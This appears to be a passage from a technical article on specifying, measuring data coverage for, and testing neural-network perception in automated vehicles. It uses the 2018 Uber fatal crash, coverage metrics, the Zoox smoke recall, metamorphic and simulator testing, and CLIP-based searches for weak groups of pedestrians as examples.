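| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the vehicle's way |

Whenever the software changed her class, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not tell how she was moving, and it usually treated her as stationary. When the class stayed the same, the software predicted her path from her recent positions and a goal it assigned to each class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. The software therefore nearly always predicted that she would stand still or travel parallel to the test vehicle, when she was walking into its path.

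The system was not designed to assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's descriptions differ slightly on whether this omission affected classification or mainly prediction. In its account of the facts, the NTSB gives the omission as the reason the system never classified her as a pedestrian. In its analysis, it states that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. Elsewhere in the report, it explains that the system could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's speed if the classification stayed constant.

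People at the company knew that pedestrians sometimes crossed away from crosswalks. Their test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operators had occasionally met such pedestrians and were trained to handle them. The software was meant to handle them too, but its specification left them out. The written limits on testing did not help, because they covered speed, road type, weather and road surface, none of which determines how people cross.

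The gap in the specification was one of several causes. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for one second, a delay meant to prevent sudden manoeuvres after false alarms. It then planned only a gentle slowdown, because even its hardest permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. The vehicle struck the pedestrian at 63 km/h. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s² when it recognised the emergency, the impact speed would have been about 28 km/h, although the software also limited how quickly braking could build up.

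The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had removed the second operator from its test vehicles and rarely checked on the remaining one. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations in Volvo's simulations, assuming ideal sensors. The board also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's lack of an approval process for such tests, and found that drugs may have impaired the pedestrian's judgement.

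Uber later added crossing outside a crosswalk to the goals its software could assign to pedestrians, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified the pedestrian correctly at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the time of the original impact. That version included several changes, so the simulation does not show how much the new crossing goal contributed.

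### Attempts to write requirements

In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) try to fill the kind of gap found in Uber's written limits. They argue that an ODD describes where a vehicle may drive, but not what it must be able to do there. They give an explicitly illustrative list of 21 behaviours, such as changing lanes or obeying a stop sign, and want each one tied to conditions and measurable criteria. Their template also has a field for the objects the vehicle must detect. This is useful for planning tests, but it again raises the question of what belongs to each class.

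Engineers can specify parts of the detector's task and leave the rest to examples. They might require the detector to report a person within three frames if that person is within 40 metres and at least half visible. This requirement fixes the range, visibility and delay but leaves "person" undefined. Other properties do not need a definition of a person. For example, mirroring a frame should mirror the detector's boxes, and adding a parked car at the edge of a scene should not stop the detector from reporting a pedestrian in the middle.

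**Human performance** can set the limit where a definition is missing. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) uses this idea to set reliability requirements for machine vision. Suppose volunteers look at street photos with more and more artificial haze, and nearly all of them find the pedestrian until only 30 per cent of the light gets through. The detector must then also cope with haze up to that point, but there is no requirement for thicker haze.

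An engineer can check a detector's output on a hazy image against the image's label or against the detector's output on a clear version of the same image. The second check needs no labels, but a detector can pass it while missing a person in both images.

The human standard fits some image changes better than others. It requires networks to tolerate the tiny brightness shifts that can fool them, because people do not notice these shifts. At night it may be too lenient, since people can fail to see an object when a laser scanner still measures a clear outline. It also does not settle whether a cardboard figure counts, because the volunteers would need an instruction for that too.

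In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) proposed treating test data as the specification of requirements and training data as the specification of the design. They observed that developers usually split one pool of data into training and test sets, so nobody decides what the test should require. When they compared the peculiarities of learned models with SQuARE, an established set of software quality standards, they found that missing requirements and poor robustness undermined its quality models most.

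In their example, 40 per cent of the test data come from fine days, 30 per cent from fine nights, 20 per cent from rainy days and 10 per cent from rainy nights. The detector has to recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians by day and 85 per cent at night. These targets are far too low for a real car, but they illustrate the benefit of setting separate ones. If pedestrians are spread across the four conditions in the same proportions as the data, the targets average 88 per cent. A detector that recognises 95 per cent by day and only 77.5 per cent at night reaches the same average but fails the night target.

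### From a missed stop sign to a dataset

In a worked example for BSI, the British standards body, Hawkins follows ISO/PAS 8800 and connects several of these approaches. The hazard is a vehicle that fails to stop at a stop sign. He derives three safety requirements from a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, the frame rate and the braking distance. The component must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames in which one is within 80 metres on the planned path, rarely report one that does not exist, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres.

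The next step turns these into requirements for the network. Its mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes, must be at least 0.90. It has to keep this score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Five data requirements follow, each with its own check:

- The images must resemble those from the vehicle's camera. The team used another camera with comparable performance and the same resolution.
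- All signs must occur on British roads. The images came from Germany, so the team removed signs that do not apply in Britain.
- Each box must enclose the whole sign, including any hidden part. The team trained the labellers and checked random samples.
- Every type of sign must have equally many examples. The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the plentiful speed-limit signs.
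- The data must contain every feasible combination of the listed conditions, of which there are up to 1,728. Heavy rain was too rare, so the team added synthetic images.

An engineer can trace each data requirement back to the hazard, but some of the steps do not follow. For example, at 50 km/h and ten frames a second, a vehicle covers the last 80 metres before a stop sign in about 58 frames. A detector can meet a target of 95 per cent of frames by missing two frames at every sign, which is probably harmless, or by missing every frame of one sign in twenty, in which case the vehicle drives past that sign without stopping.

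Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Because precision cannot exceed 1, the area cannot exceed the highest recall. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs and makes no false detections can therefore score 0.90 but fail the 95 per cent requirement on the same frames. Hawkins does note that developers have to justify that the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements.

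The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. Where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that more than 99 per cent of such frames must be free of false detections, which at ten frames a second still allows false detections in almost six frames a minute. It could also mean that only false detections with a confidence above 99 per cent are forbidden, which would allow any number at 98 per cent.

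The data also lacks British signs that Germany does not have, and removing German signs does not add them. A "50" in a red circle looks much the same in both countries but means kilometres per hour in Germany and miles per hour in Britain, so the planner needs the country as an input even when the detector identifies the sign correctly.

Hawkins also wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. His chosen model kept its score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. Comparing it with drivers requires measuring how well people see signs at the same haze level.

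### Learning without a complete specification

Engineers arguably use learning because they cannot write the specification. If they could define a pedestrian in pixels, they could program the detector by hand. Abrecht and colleagues call it a virtue of neural networks that they are suited to problems nobody can describe in detail.

The objection holds for appearance, but it is much weaker for distance, delay, the relative severity of errors and the behaviour of road users, all of which people can put into words. For example, "a pedestrian may cross anywhere" can be stated without describing pixels. Hawkins's requirements are incomplete and partly flawed, but because he wrote them down, readers can find the flaws before anyone trains a network.

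A partial specification can also help engineers choose between networks that fit the data equally well. The functions $f$, $g$ and $h$ from the earlier example fit the same four points, where low values of $x$ represent person-like outlines and high values represent post-like ones. Suppose an engineer adds the rule that the score for "pedestrian" must never rise as $x$ increases. This rule excludes both $h$, whose score rises just after 4, and $g$, whose score rises after 5, without requiring any new labels.

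But if the object at 4.25 is a person crouching beside a parked car, the rule excludes the only function that finds them. A colleague who has seen people crouch beside cars can read the rule and object to it. If the same assumption exists only as images missing from the training set, somebody has to discover the omission in the data before anyone can object.

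## How to measure what the data leave out

A team can look for what a dataset lacks by comparing it with a written list of conditions from the operational design domain or with a second collection of drives. The team can also estimate from the recordings alone how often the car will meet something new. The numbers from all these methods are less objective than they look because they depend heavily on how people chose to describe a scene.

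### Pairs and triples instead of every combination

If a team describes each scene by ten conditions, such as the light, the weather, the road surface and the posture of the nearest pedestrian, and allows four values for each, there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible combinations. A car that recorded a new combination every minute, day and night, would need about two years to record them all. On real roads it would take longer, because the car would mostly encounter the same ordinary combinations again.

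Combinatorial testing, a method from hardware and software testing, requires only that the data contain every pair of values from two different conditions, such as night and rain, whatever the other eight conditions are. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten conditions and 4 × 4 ways to set them, which makes 720 pairs. The same calculation for triples gives 120 × 64 = 7,680. Each scene contains 45 pairs. If every combination can occur, there is always a scene that contains at least a sixteenth of the pairs still missing, so about 100 well-chosen scenes can cover all 720. By the same argument, about 570 scenes can cover all the triples.

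Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, turned this idea into a measure for driving data, which they call k-projection coverage. A team calculates it in four steps:

1. People who know the domain choose the conditions and their possible values, and every scene gets one value for each condition.
2. The team chooses a small number $k$, such as 2 for pairs.
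3. For every selection $\Delta$ of $k$ conditions, it ignores the other conditions and counts how many combinations of values occur in the data $D$ and how many could occur.
4. It adds up both counts over all selections and divides the first total by the second.

$$\mathrm{cov}_k(D) = \frac{\sum_{|\Delta|=k} \text{combinations of } \Delta \text{ that occur in } D}{\sum_{|\Delta|=k} \text{combinations of } \Delta \text{ that could occur}}$$

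Rules can remove impossible combinations from the denominator, such as driving in the second lane of a road that has only one. Weights can demand more examples where they matter more. If "night" and "crouching" each have a weight of 3, the data need nine scenes of someone crouching at night before that pair counts in full. For 20 conditions with three values each, Cheng and colleagues calculate 3,486,784,401 full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. (They also give 10,260 triples, but their own formula gives 1,140 × 27 = 30,780.)

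In *nn-dependability-kit*, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) applied the measure to six photos of a motorway near Munich, described by weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface. The photos contain 6 of the 72 possible combinations, or 8 per cent, but 32 of the 57 possible pairs of values, or 56 per cent. Their software then proposed the most useful next image, a cloudy night in the inner lane of a dry right-hand bend. It would add seven pairs and raise pair coverage to 68 per cent.

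### Every pair present, one triple missing

A dataset can reach full pair coverage and still lack the most dangerous combination. The table below lists four images of a pedestrian scene, described by three conditions with two values each. The last column assumes a detector whose raw score starts at 3 and drops by 1.2 for each of night, a wet road and a crouching posture.

| Image | Light | Road | Pedestrian | Raw score |
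|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | standing | 3.0 |
| 2 | day | wet | crouching | 0.6 |
| 3 | night | dry | crouching | 0.6 |
| 4 | night | wet | standing | 0.6 |

All 12 possible pairs occur in the images, so pair coverage is 100 per cent. With a confidence threshold of 50 per cent, the detector finds all four people. But the images contain only four of the eight possible triples, and one missing triple is a person crouching on a wet road at night. The detector gives that person a raw score of −0.6, which corresponds to a confidence of 35 per cent, so it discards the detection.

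Pair coverage is therefore a sensible goal if failures need at most two unusual conditions at once, but nobody knows in advance whether this holds for a given network. Raising $k$ to 3 would expose the gap in this example, but with more conditions, the data can still leave out combinations of four.

### Coverage of the domain and coverage of the recordings

A list of scenario types can also omit situations that appear in the team's own recordings. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, therefore measure both how much of the domain the collected scenarios cover and how much of the driving data the catalogue of scenario types covers.

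They tested their measures on HighD, a set of drone videos from six places on German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. Software sorted the traffic into ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in, and attached 18 tags, such as "truck" or "faster vehicle". Each pairing of a tag with a category is one entry. If the team wants at least $n$ scenarios in an entry and has $N$, the entry's score is $N/n$, capped at 1. Coverage of the domain is the average score of all 180 entries. Because of the cap, thousands of ordinary scenarios cannot make up for a lack of rare ones. Every tag occurred at least ten times in every category, so coverage for $n = 10$ was 100 per cent. It was lower for $n = 100$, partly because only 12 scenarios had a car changing lanes with a vehicle behind it while another vehicle moved to the right, which gave that entry a score of 0.12.

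At least one of the ten categories described about 75 per cent of all moments in the recordings. In the rest, either there were no other vehicles or none matched a category. Adding one category, "no vehicle ahead", would have raised this score to 100 per cent. De Gelder and colleagues warn that a catalogue with only two entries, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also score 100 per cent. The score can thus rise because the catalogue has become vaguer, and it also rises when the software reports scenarios that did not happen.

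The two goals conflict somewhat. Adding categories for rare events describes more of the recordings, but each new category needs its own examples with every tag. Neither score is useful outside the chosen list. HighD contains only cars and trucks, so even perfect scores on both measures would be no evidence about a pedestrian detector.

Scenes that match none of the listed patterns show where the list is incomplete. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, searched scenes from the nuPlan dataset for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or leaving a roundabout. They found no match for 2 per cent of the scenes from Boston (1,618 of 72,480) and 3 per cent of those from Singapore (5,457 of 179,144). In one of these unmatched scenes, the car was apparently in a car park.

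All such counts require knowing the conditions in each recording. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, found that driving datasets usually label moving objects well but rarely record the exact weather or temporary changes to the road. They suggest looking up past weather in an online service and the road layout in OpenStreetMap. However, the weather service relies on models, so it may report rain where the camera recorded a dry road. A team that uses such estimates can therefore count a condition as covered without having any images of it.

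### Simulated traffic compared with recorded traffic

Comparing a dataset with a second one can reveal gaps without a list of possible conditions. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) compared 2,050 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA with 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, a collection of recordings from six US cities. Each scene lasts 11 seconds. They turned the traffic into graphs whose nodes are road users, labeled with type and speed, and whose edges are relations between them, such as one driving ahead of another or coming from the opposite direction. They searched the graphs for 18 patterns of two to five road users.

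| Pattern | Argoverse scenes | CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle follows another | 31.8% | 42.3% |

The 0.3 per cent is only about six simulated scenes. A dataset can also contain a pattern but lack some of the speeds at which it occurs. Mühlenstädt and Bause count a speed range as a gap if it holds at least 0.5 per cent of the real cases and its share of the CARLA cases is less than 15 per cent of its share of the real ones. In one common pattern, with one vehicle ahead and another in the next lane, they found such gaps for the neighbouring vehicle between 12 and 15 m/s, which is ordinary city speed.

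They also report large gaps for patterns that occur together in one scene, but those results are hard to interpret because they use pattern names that do not appear in the list of 18. The other figures describe traffic generated by one script in CARLA, and another script could produce a different mix. The graphs omit lighting, weather and clothing, so two scenes with identical graphs can produce very different camera images. The comparison also misses anything absent from both datasets.

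Mühlenstädt and Bause had to define their patterns by hand, so they also trained a network to represent each graph by 192 numbers, with similar scenes close together. A region with many real scenes and no simulated ones would then reveal a gap that nobody had listed. They propose this check and show maps of the scenes, but do not report how many gaps it finds.

### Letting a model count the scenes

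Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) report in *SCOUT* that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label one scene. They built a system to automate this work for 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. They started with 10,000 labelled scenes from a fleet of automated vehicles and trained a large vision-language model on 8,000 of them. They then used this model to label another 80,000 scenes, on which they trained and tested SCOUT, a much smaller network. SCOUT uses features that the vehicle's perception software has already computed and takes about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the large model.

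On the 2,000 remaining scenes, SCOUT reached an average F1 score of 0.80 and the large model 0.84. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of reported conflicts that the reference labels confirm. Those labels are uncertain because Yildiz and colleagues describe them in one place as mostly automated and in another as the work of experts.

Their agreement figures for the large model are also hard to reconcile. It matched all 68 labels in 76.2 per cent of scenes but agreed on only 84.5 per cent of individual labels. Both figures can be true only if it disagreed on an average of about two thirds of the labels in the remaining scenes.

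A falsely reported conflict can harm a coverage measure more than a missed one. Suppose a certain conflict never occurs in 90,000 scenes, but the model mistakenly reports it in one scene out of 1,000. The count then includes about 90 examples, which hides the gap. A person can discover this quickly by checking a handful of those scenes, so rare categories are worth checking by hand even when the rest of the count is automatic.

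### Coverage of the network's units

Neuron coverage, an idea taken from code coverage, is measured on the network rather than the scenes. It is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold, often zero, for at least one test input. If a unit stays at zero during all tests, the tests have not exercised the part of the network's function that depends on that unit being active.

The functions $g$ and $h$ from the earlier example show where neuron coverage helps and where it fails. The only ReLU unit in $g$ outputs zero at all four training points, so coverage is zero, which correctly shows that nobody has tested the region beyond 5. One test at 5.5 raises coverage to 100 per cent but misses the errors, because $g$ correctly outputs −1 for a post there and goes wrong only beyond 6. In $h$, a single test at 5 activates all three units and gives the right answer, so coverage is complete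 even though the test hasn't revealed the false spike at 4.25.

Stricter criteria require tests to show that each unit is activated by particular units in the layer before. Cheng and colleagues argued in 2018 that classical structural criteria are either trivial or intractable for neural networks. They are trivial for smooth units, which have no branches to cover, and intractable for ReLU units, because 100 of them can have up to $2^{100}$ patterns of active and inactive units. Cheng and colleagues add that nobody can fix the meaning of an individual unit in advance. A team that finds a unit without a test therefore cannot work out from it which scenes to record.

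*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) tested neuron coverage by generating images designed to increase it. Higher coverage was associated with fewer detected defects, less natural images and a stronger bias towards certain classes. This is evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but it does not rule out that an inactive unit can sometimes be a useful hint of a gap in the data.

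*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) makes the best later case for looking inside the network. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues argue that showing a network has been tested thoroughly requires knowledge of its internal structure. They use the layers to divide the possible images into classes, then run statistical tests to estimate the remaining error probability and its upper confidence limit. Unlike neuron coverage, these tests count errors. The researchers developed the method for networks that detect obstacles in front of freight trains, so its value for city streets is still unclear.

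### How often the next scene is new

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses rare combinations to estimate how much remains unseen. If $N_1$ combinations occur exactly once in $N$ independent scenes, then

$$P(\text{next scene shows a new combination}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

If we remove one scene from the dataset and treat it as the next scene, its combination is new to the remaining scenes exactly when it occurred only once in the full dataset. If 200 combinations occur once among 1,000,000 scenes, the estimated chance that the next scene shows a new combination is therefore about 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. A car that meets an independent scene every ten seconds would see a new combination about every 14 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would see about 72 an hour.

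The estimate can be calculated without knowing how many combinations exist, but the scenes must be independent. Suppose a million frames come from 10,000 short scenes of 100 frames each, and conditions stay constant within a scene. Every combination then occurs at least 100 times, so the estimate from single frames is zero. If 5,000 of those scenes each show a combination that occurs in no other scene, the estimate from whole scenes is 50 per cent. Counting whole scenes, or preferably whole drives, avoids most of this error, but drives along the same street in the same week are still not independent.

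The mix of scenes also has to stay the same. A team cannot use summer recordings from one city to predict how often a car will meet something new in winter or in another city. The estimate depends on the list of conditions too. If the team removes the pedestrian's posture from its ten conditions, combinations that differed only in posture merge. The number of combinations that occur only once can then only fall or stay the same, so the data can look more complete even though nobody has recorded anything new.

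Finally, a new combination is not necessarily dangerous. The 0.02 per cent may include a cyclist in unusual evening light, whom the detector finds easily, and a person lying on the road, whom it misses.

### Failure-free trials and failure-free miles

When a test finds no failures at all, the rule of three limits how high the failure rate could still be. If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

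$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a detector finds 3,000 different pedestrians without a miss, a team can state with 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most about one in 1,000 under the same conditions. If it finds only 20 people without a miss, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 15 per cent, close to the exact figure of 14 per cent given in the first section for people crouching beside parked cars.

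Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety*. People in the United States died in road traffic at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are better than people takes longer still. Mühlenstädt and Bause cite earlier work by Wachenfeld and Winner, who put it at billions of test kilometres and called the problem the "approval-trap".

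Large robotaxi fleets are getting closer to such distances, and Waymo reported more than 200 million fully autonomous miles in 2026. But the calculation assumes that the system and the mix of roads stay the same, while Waymo has changed its software, vehicles and cities over that distance. Strictly, the count should restart after every update, because a retrained network can have different weaknesses. The human death rate also covers roads and weather that a robotaxi may never encounter, so a fair comparison needs the human rate for the streets and conditions in which the robotaxi drives.

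The mileage also gives little information about individual gaps. Deaths are so rare that a fleet could fail for years to detect people crouching at night and still not kill one, if few such people were in its way. Counting missed detections gives evidence much sooner, but it requires correct labels for the recorded scenes.

### Wrong outputs under conditions that the data cover

Coverage measures count inputs without checking the network's outputs. Full pair coverage needs only one scene for each pair, and a detector that misses 30 per cent of people in some condition still has a 70 per cent chance of passing a single test in that condition. To bound the miss rate at 1 per cent for each of the 720 pairs, the rule of three requires 300 independent scenes of each pair without a miss. Each scene counts towards 45 pairs, so the total is at least 4,800 scenes. The same standard for all 1,048,576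 combinations would require about 315 million scenes.

The miss rate for a pair of conditions is an average over everything else that varies in the scene, so it can be low even if the detector usually misses people in a rare posture. Similarly, a hundred training examples of a condition help little if they all show one person on one street.

Braat and colleagues tested how well coverage predicts errors. They used scenes from Singapore to train a network that plans a vehicle's path, then tested it on scenes from Boston. They scored each Boston scene by multiplying its coverage in the Singapore data by a factor that decreased with the scene's complexity. The score correlated with four measures of planning error at only −0.09 to −0.10, so it accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in each. The share of badly missed paths even rose from the lowest to the middle range of the score.

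They suggest two reasons. A network with little relevant training can still be right, for example when the car only has to wait behind a stationary vehicle. Their nine patterns may also leave out important context, perhaps including the side of the road, since traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston and none of the patterns records this. The study concerned planning, and its score mixed coverage with complexity, so the correlation for a pedestrian detector could be higher or lower. But a team cannot assume that a high coverage score means few errors.

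### Heavy smoke and the conditions nobody listed

On 20 June 2026, an unoccupied robotaxi operated by Amazon's subsidiary Zoox encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene (Reuters, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026). The vehicle braked sharply and stopped (Quartz, 2026). It then reversed under guidance from a remote employee, and firefighters closed two of the three lanes with traffic cones. Nobody was injured. In July, Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles in its fleet.

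The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gave Zoox's recall the subject line *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), where ADS stands for automated driving system. Zoox's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), describes an update that "enhances existing capability of detecting and responding to heavy smoke", which implies that the software could already respond to some smoke. In the wording Quartz quotes, the update improves the detection of emergency scenes by "adding the ability" to handle heavy smoke in certain situations, which leaves open whether the software could respond to any smoke before. Neither wording establishes whether the training data lacked smoke, the labels omitted it, or the system detected it and then chose the wrong manoeuvre.

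Smoke illustrates how a coverage measure can fail. Suppose a team's list has the conditions "rain", "fog" and "snow", each with the values none, light and heavy. If a labeller marks a frame of a smoke-filled street as "no fog", it counts as clear weather, and if they mark it as "heavy fog", it counts as an example of fog. The data can reach 100 per cent coverage of all pairs and triples with or without smoke, and the Good–Turing estimate cannot count smoke as new until someone adds it to the list, perhaps after reading an incident report or looking at scenes that fit the existing categories badly.

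Adding smoke to the list after one event still leaves its frequency uncertain. Zoox told NHTSA that it had experienced no other event of this kind. If such events occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number over the same driving is 0.025 to 5.6. The true rate could therefore be as low as one-fortieth of the observed rate, or more than five times as high.

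## Finding errors before release by testing and formal verification

A coverage measure can help a team decide which conditions to test and when to stop, but the team can't tell whether a test has failed without knowing the correct output. Hoss and colleagues call this knowledge the reference, and software testers call its source the test oracle. For a program that sorts numbers, the oracle is simple because anyone can check whether the output is in order. For a detector given a new street photo, there is no oracle until somebody draws boxes around the objects, and the labelling guide may not specify exactly where the boxes belong.

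On a test drive, a second, better perception system can record the same scene and supply the reference. Such a system is expensive and can only record scenes that occur during the drive. Most of the methods below therefore avoid labelling each new image by hand.

### Comparing two outputs

Metamorphic testing can find a detector's errors without labeled frames. A tester changes a frame in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, runs the detector on both versions and reports an error if the two outputs are not related as expected. A slight blur, for example, should leave every bounding box in place.

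In *DeepTest* (2018), Tian, Pei and colleagues applied this method to networks that computed a steering angle from a road photo. They blurred, rotated and shifted the photos and added artificial fog and rain. Slightly different steering angles can all be safe, so they counted only deviations above a tolerance as errors. They reported thousands of errors in three now-obsolete networks from a public competition.

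Cheng and colleagues built similar changes into their toolbox nn-dependability-kit and tried them on a network for German traffic signs. Random noise cut its confidence in one "end of no overtaking" sign from 100 to 16.6 per cent. Across the whole dataset, haze and fog hardly lowered the confidence, but the network did poorly with artificial snow and with small changes computed from its weights. Such results depend on the task and on how the software simulates the weather. In the tests by Schmidt and colleagues, simulated fog clearly worsened the output of two street-scene networks.

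Like the earlier comparison of hazy and clear images, every metamorphic test misses errors that occur in both versions. Suppose a detector misses the same 20 of 1,000 people in both the clear and hazy photos, and another 30 only in the hazy ones. The comparison reveals 30 errors, but the detector misses 50 people in haze. The expected relation between the two outputs can also be wrong. Mirroring a "keep right" sign turns it into a "keep left" sign, so a correct classifier has to change its answer.

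### Searching a simulator for failures

A simulator has a built-in oracle, because the software that places a pedestrian in the scene also stores her position. A guided search usually finds rare failures sooner than random sampling of scenes. The tester first chooses what may vary, such as the pedestrian's distance, the height of the sun and the brightness of her coat. An optimiser then renders a scene, reads the detector's confidence for the pedestrian, changes the scene slightly and keeps the change if the confidence falls.

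The starting point can determine whether a search finds an error, as with the function $h$ from the earlier example, which has a false spike between two posts. Suppose every object between $x = 3.5$ and $x = 5$ is a post. The output is wrongly positive from about 4.14 to 4.33, so an object chosen at random from this range has a 13 per cent chance of revealing the error. A search that always moves towards higher outputs finds the spike from any start between 4 and 5, which is two thirds of the range. From a start below 4, it moves down to 3.5 and stops without finding an error. A tester therefore needs many starting points. The share of searches that find a failure does not measure how often the detector fails on the road, because the optimiser is designed to find failures.

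Two older experiments tested whether failures in one setting also occur in another. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues searched for failures of a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. They found critical scenes in both, but the same scenes led to notably different safety violations in the two simulators. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated simulated pedestrian crossings with a real car on a test track. Most, but not all, of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track.

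Both experiments used simulators that developers have since improved, and the track test measured the behaviour of the whole car rather than errors in single images. Hoss and colleagues consider real-world tests of perception indispensable because sensors interact with the real environment in complex ways that are hard to reproduce. This is a reason to expect that simulated and real-world results for perception will continue to differ.

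A simulated failure is therefore best treated as a possible error until it has been checked in the real world. A team can rebuild a sample of the failed scenes on a track and count how many fail again. If 10 of 20 do, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all simulated failures that would recur on the track is wide, from 27 to 73 per cent. The team should also rebuild some scenes that the detector passed, because a simulator can miss errors that occur on the track.

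### Scenes produced by generative models

A generative model learns from photos to produce new images, which can look more like camera pictures than a hand-built simulator's images do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test tasks that uses such a model. The model receives a distance and four numbers that vary the scenery, and generates a small image of a vehicle at that distance ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the image. In each task, the five inputs can vary within small ranges, and the goal is to determine whether the estimate can leave a slightly larger range around the requested distance.

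The best tools in the competition found such failures in 12 of the 21 tasks and proved that 8 others contain none. SobolBox, which relies on search alone, tries settings spread evenly over the allowed ranges and refines the most promising ones. It found failures in 10 tasks but gave two wrong answers. SobolBox can declare a task safe when it finds no violation, a verdict its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound.

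A failure in these tasks may mean that the second network misjudged the distance or that the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place. Testers therefore still lack an oracle, this time for the generator's output, because nobody has checked whether the image shows what they asked for.

Text-to-image models have the same problem. Suppose a team asks for 1,000 pictures of a person crouching beside a parked car, and 30 of them contain no person. If the detector misses 1 per cent of the people in the other 970, the test records about 40 misses, but 30 of those are correct outputs because the picture has no person in it. Someone has to check the apparent failures before the team acts on them.

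In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) add that generated images may bias a test because they differ from the images the network normally receives. The researchers searched existing, labelled photos instead.

### Weak groups in labelled photos

Labelled test photos do have an oracle, but an average over them can hide a group of people whom the detector often misses. Collecting all the misses in one folder does not reveal what they have in common. Earlier methods grouped images by their features and left someone to work out what each group showed. Gannamaneni and colleagues start from descriptions that people already understand:

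1. Safety experts list the relevant properties and their possible values, such as age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden.
2. For each pedestrian in the test set, the software records whether the detector found them.
3. The vision-language model CLIP chooses the value that best fits the picture of each pedestrian.
4. A search program called SliceLine goes through combinations of values and ranks the groups by their error rate and size.

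The result might be that the detector often misses men who are more than 90 per cent hidden. A team can then record more people who match this description.

CLIP often assigns wrong values to small, dark or half-hidden figures. An earlier evaluation, which Gannamaneni and colleagues cite, found that it worked well on portraits of celebrities but worse on pedestrians in Cityscapes. They therefore correct the error rates for wrong values. Let $e_1$ be the miss rate among people whom CLIP calls crouching and $e_0$ the miss rate among everyone else. Let $q_1$ be the share of the first group who really crouch and $q_0$ the share of the second group who really do not. The estimated miss rate for crouching people is then

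$$e = \frac{e_1 q_0 - e_0 (1 - q_1)}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

Suppose CLIP labels 1,000 people as crouching, of whom 400 are, and labels the other 9,000 as not crouching, of whom 90 are. The detector misses 30 per cent of people who are crouching and 2 per cent of those who are not. The observed miss rates are then 13.2 per cent for people labelled as crouching and 2.3 per cent for the rest, so the detector's weakness on crouching people looks less than half as large as it is. With $q_1 = 0.4$ and $q_0 = 0.99$, the formula recovers the true 30 per cent.

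The formula assumes that CLIP and the detector make their errors independently, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this does not always hold. A person in deep shadow, for example, may be difficult for both. If the detector misses 25 per cent of the crouching people CLIP recognises and 60 per cent of those CLIP overlooks, the true miss rate is 31 per cent, but the formula gives only 24. Their full formula has extra terms for this dependence, but estimating them requires a hand-labelled sample.

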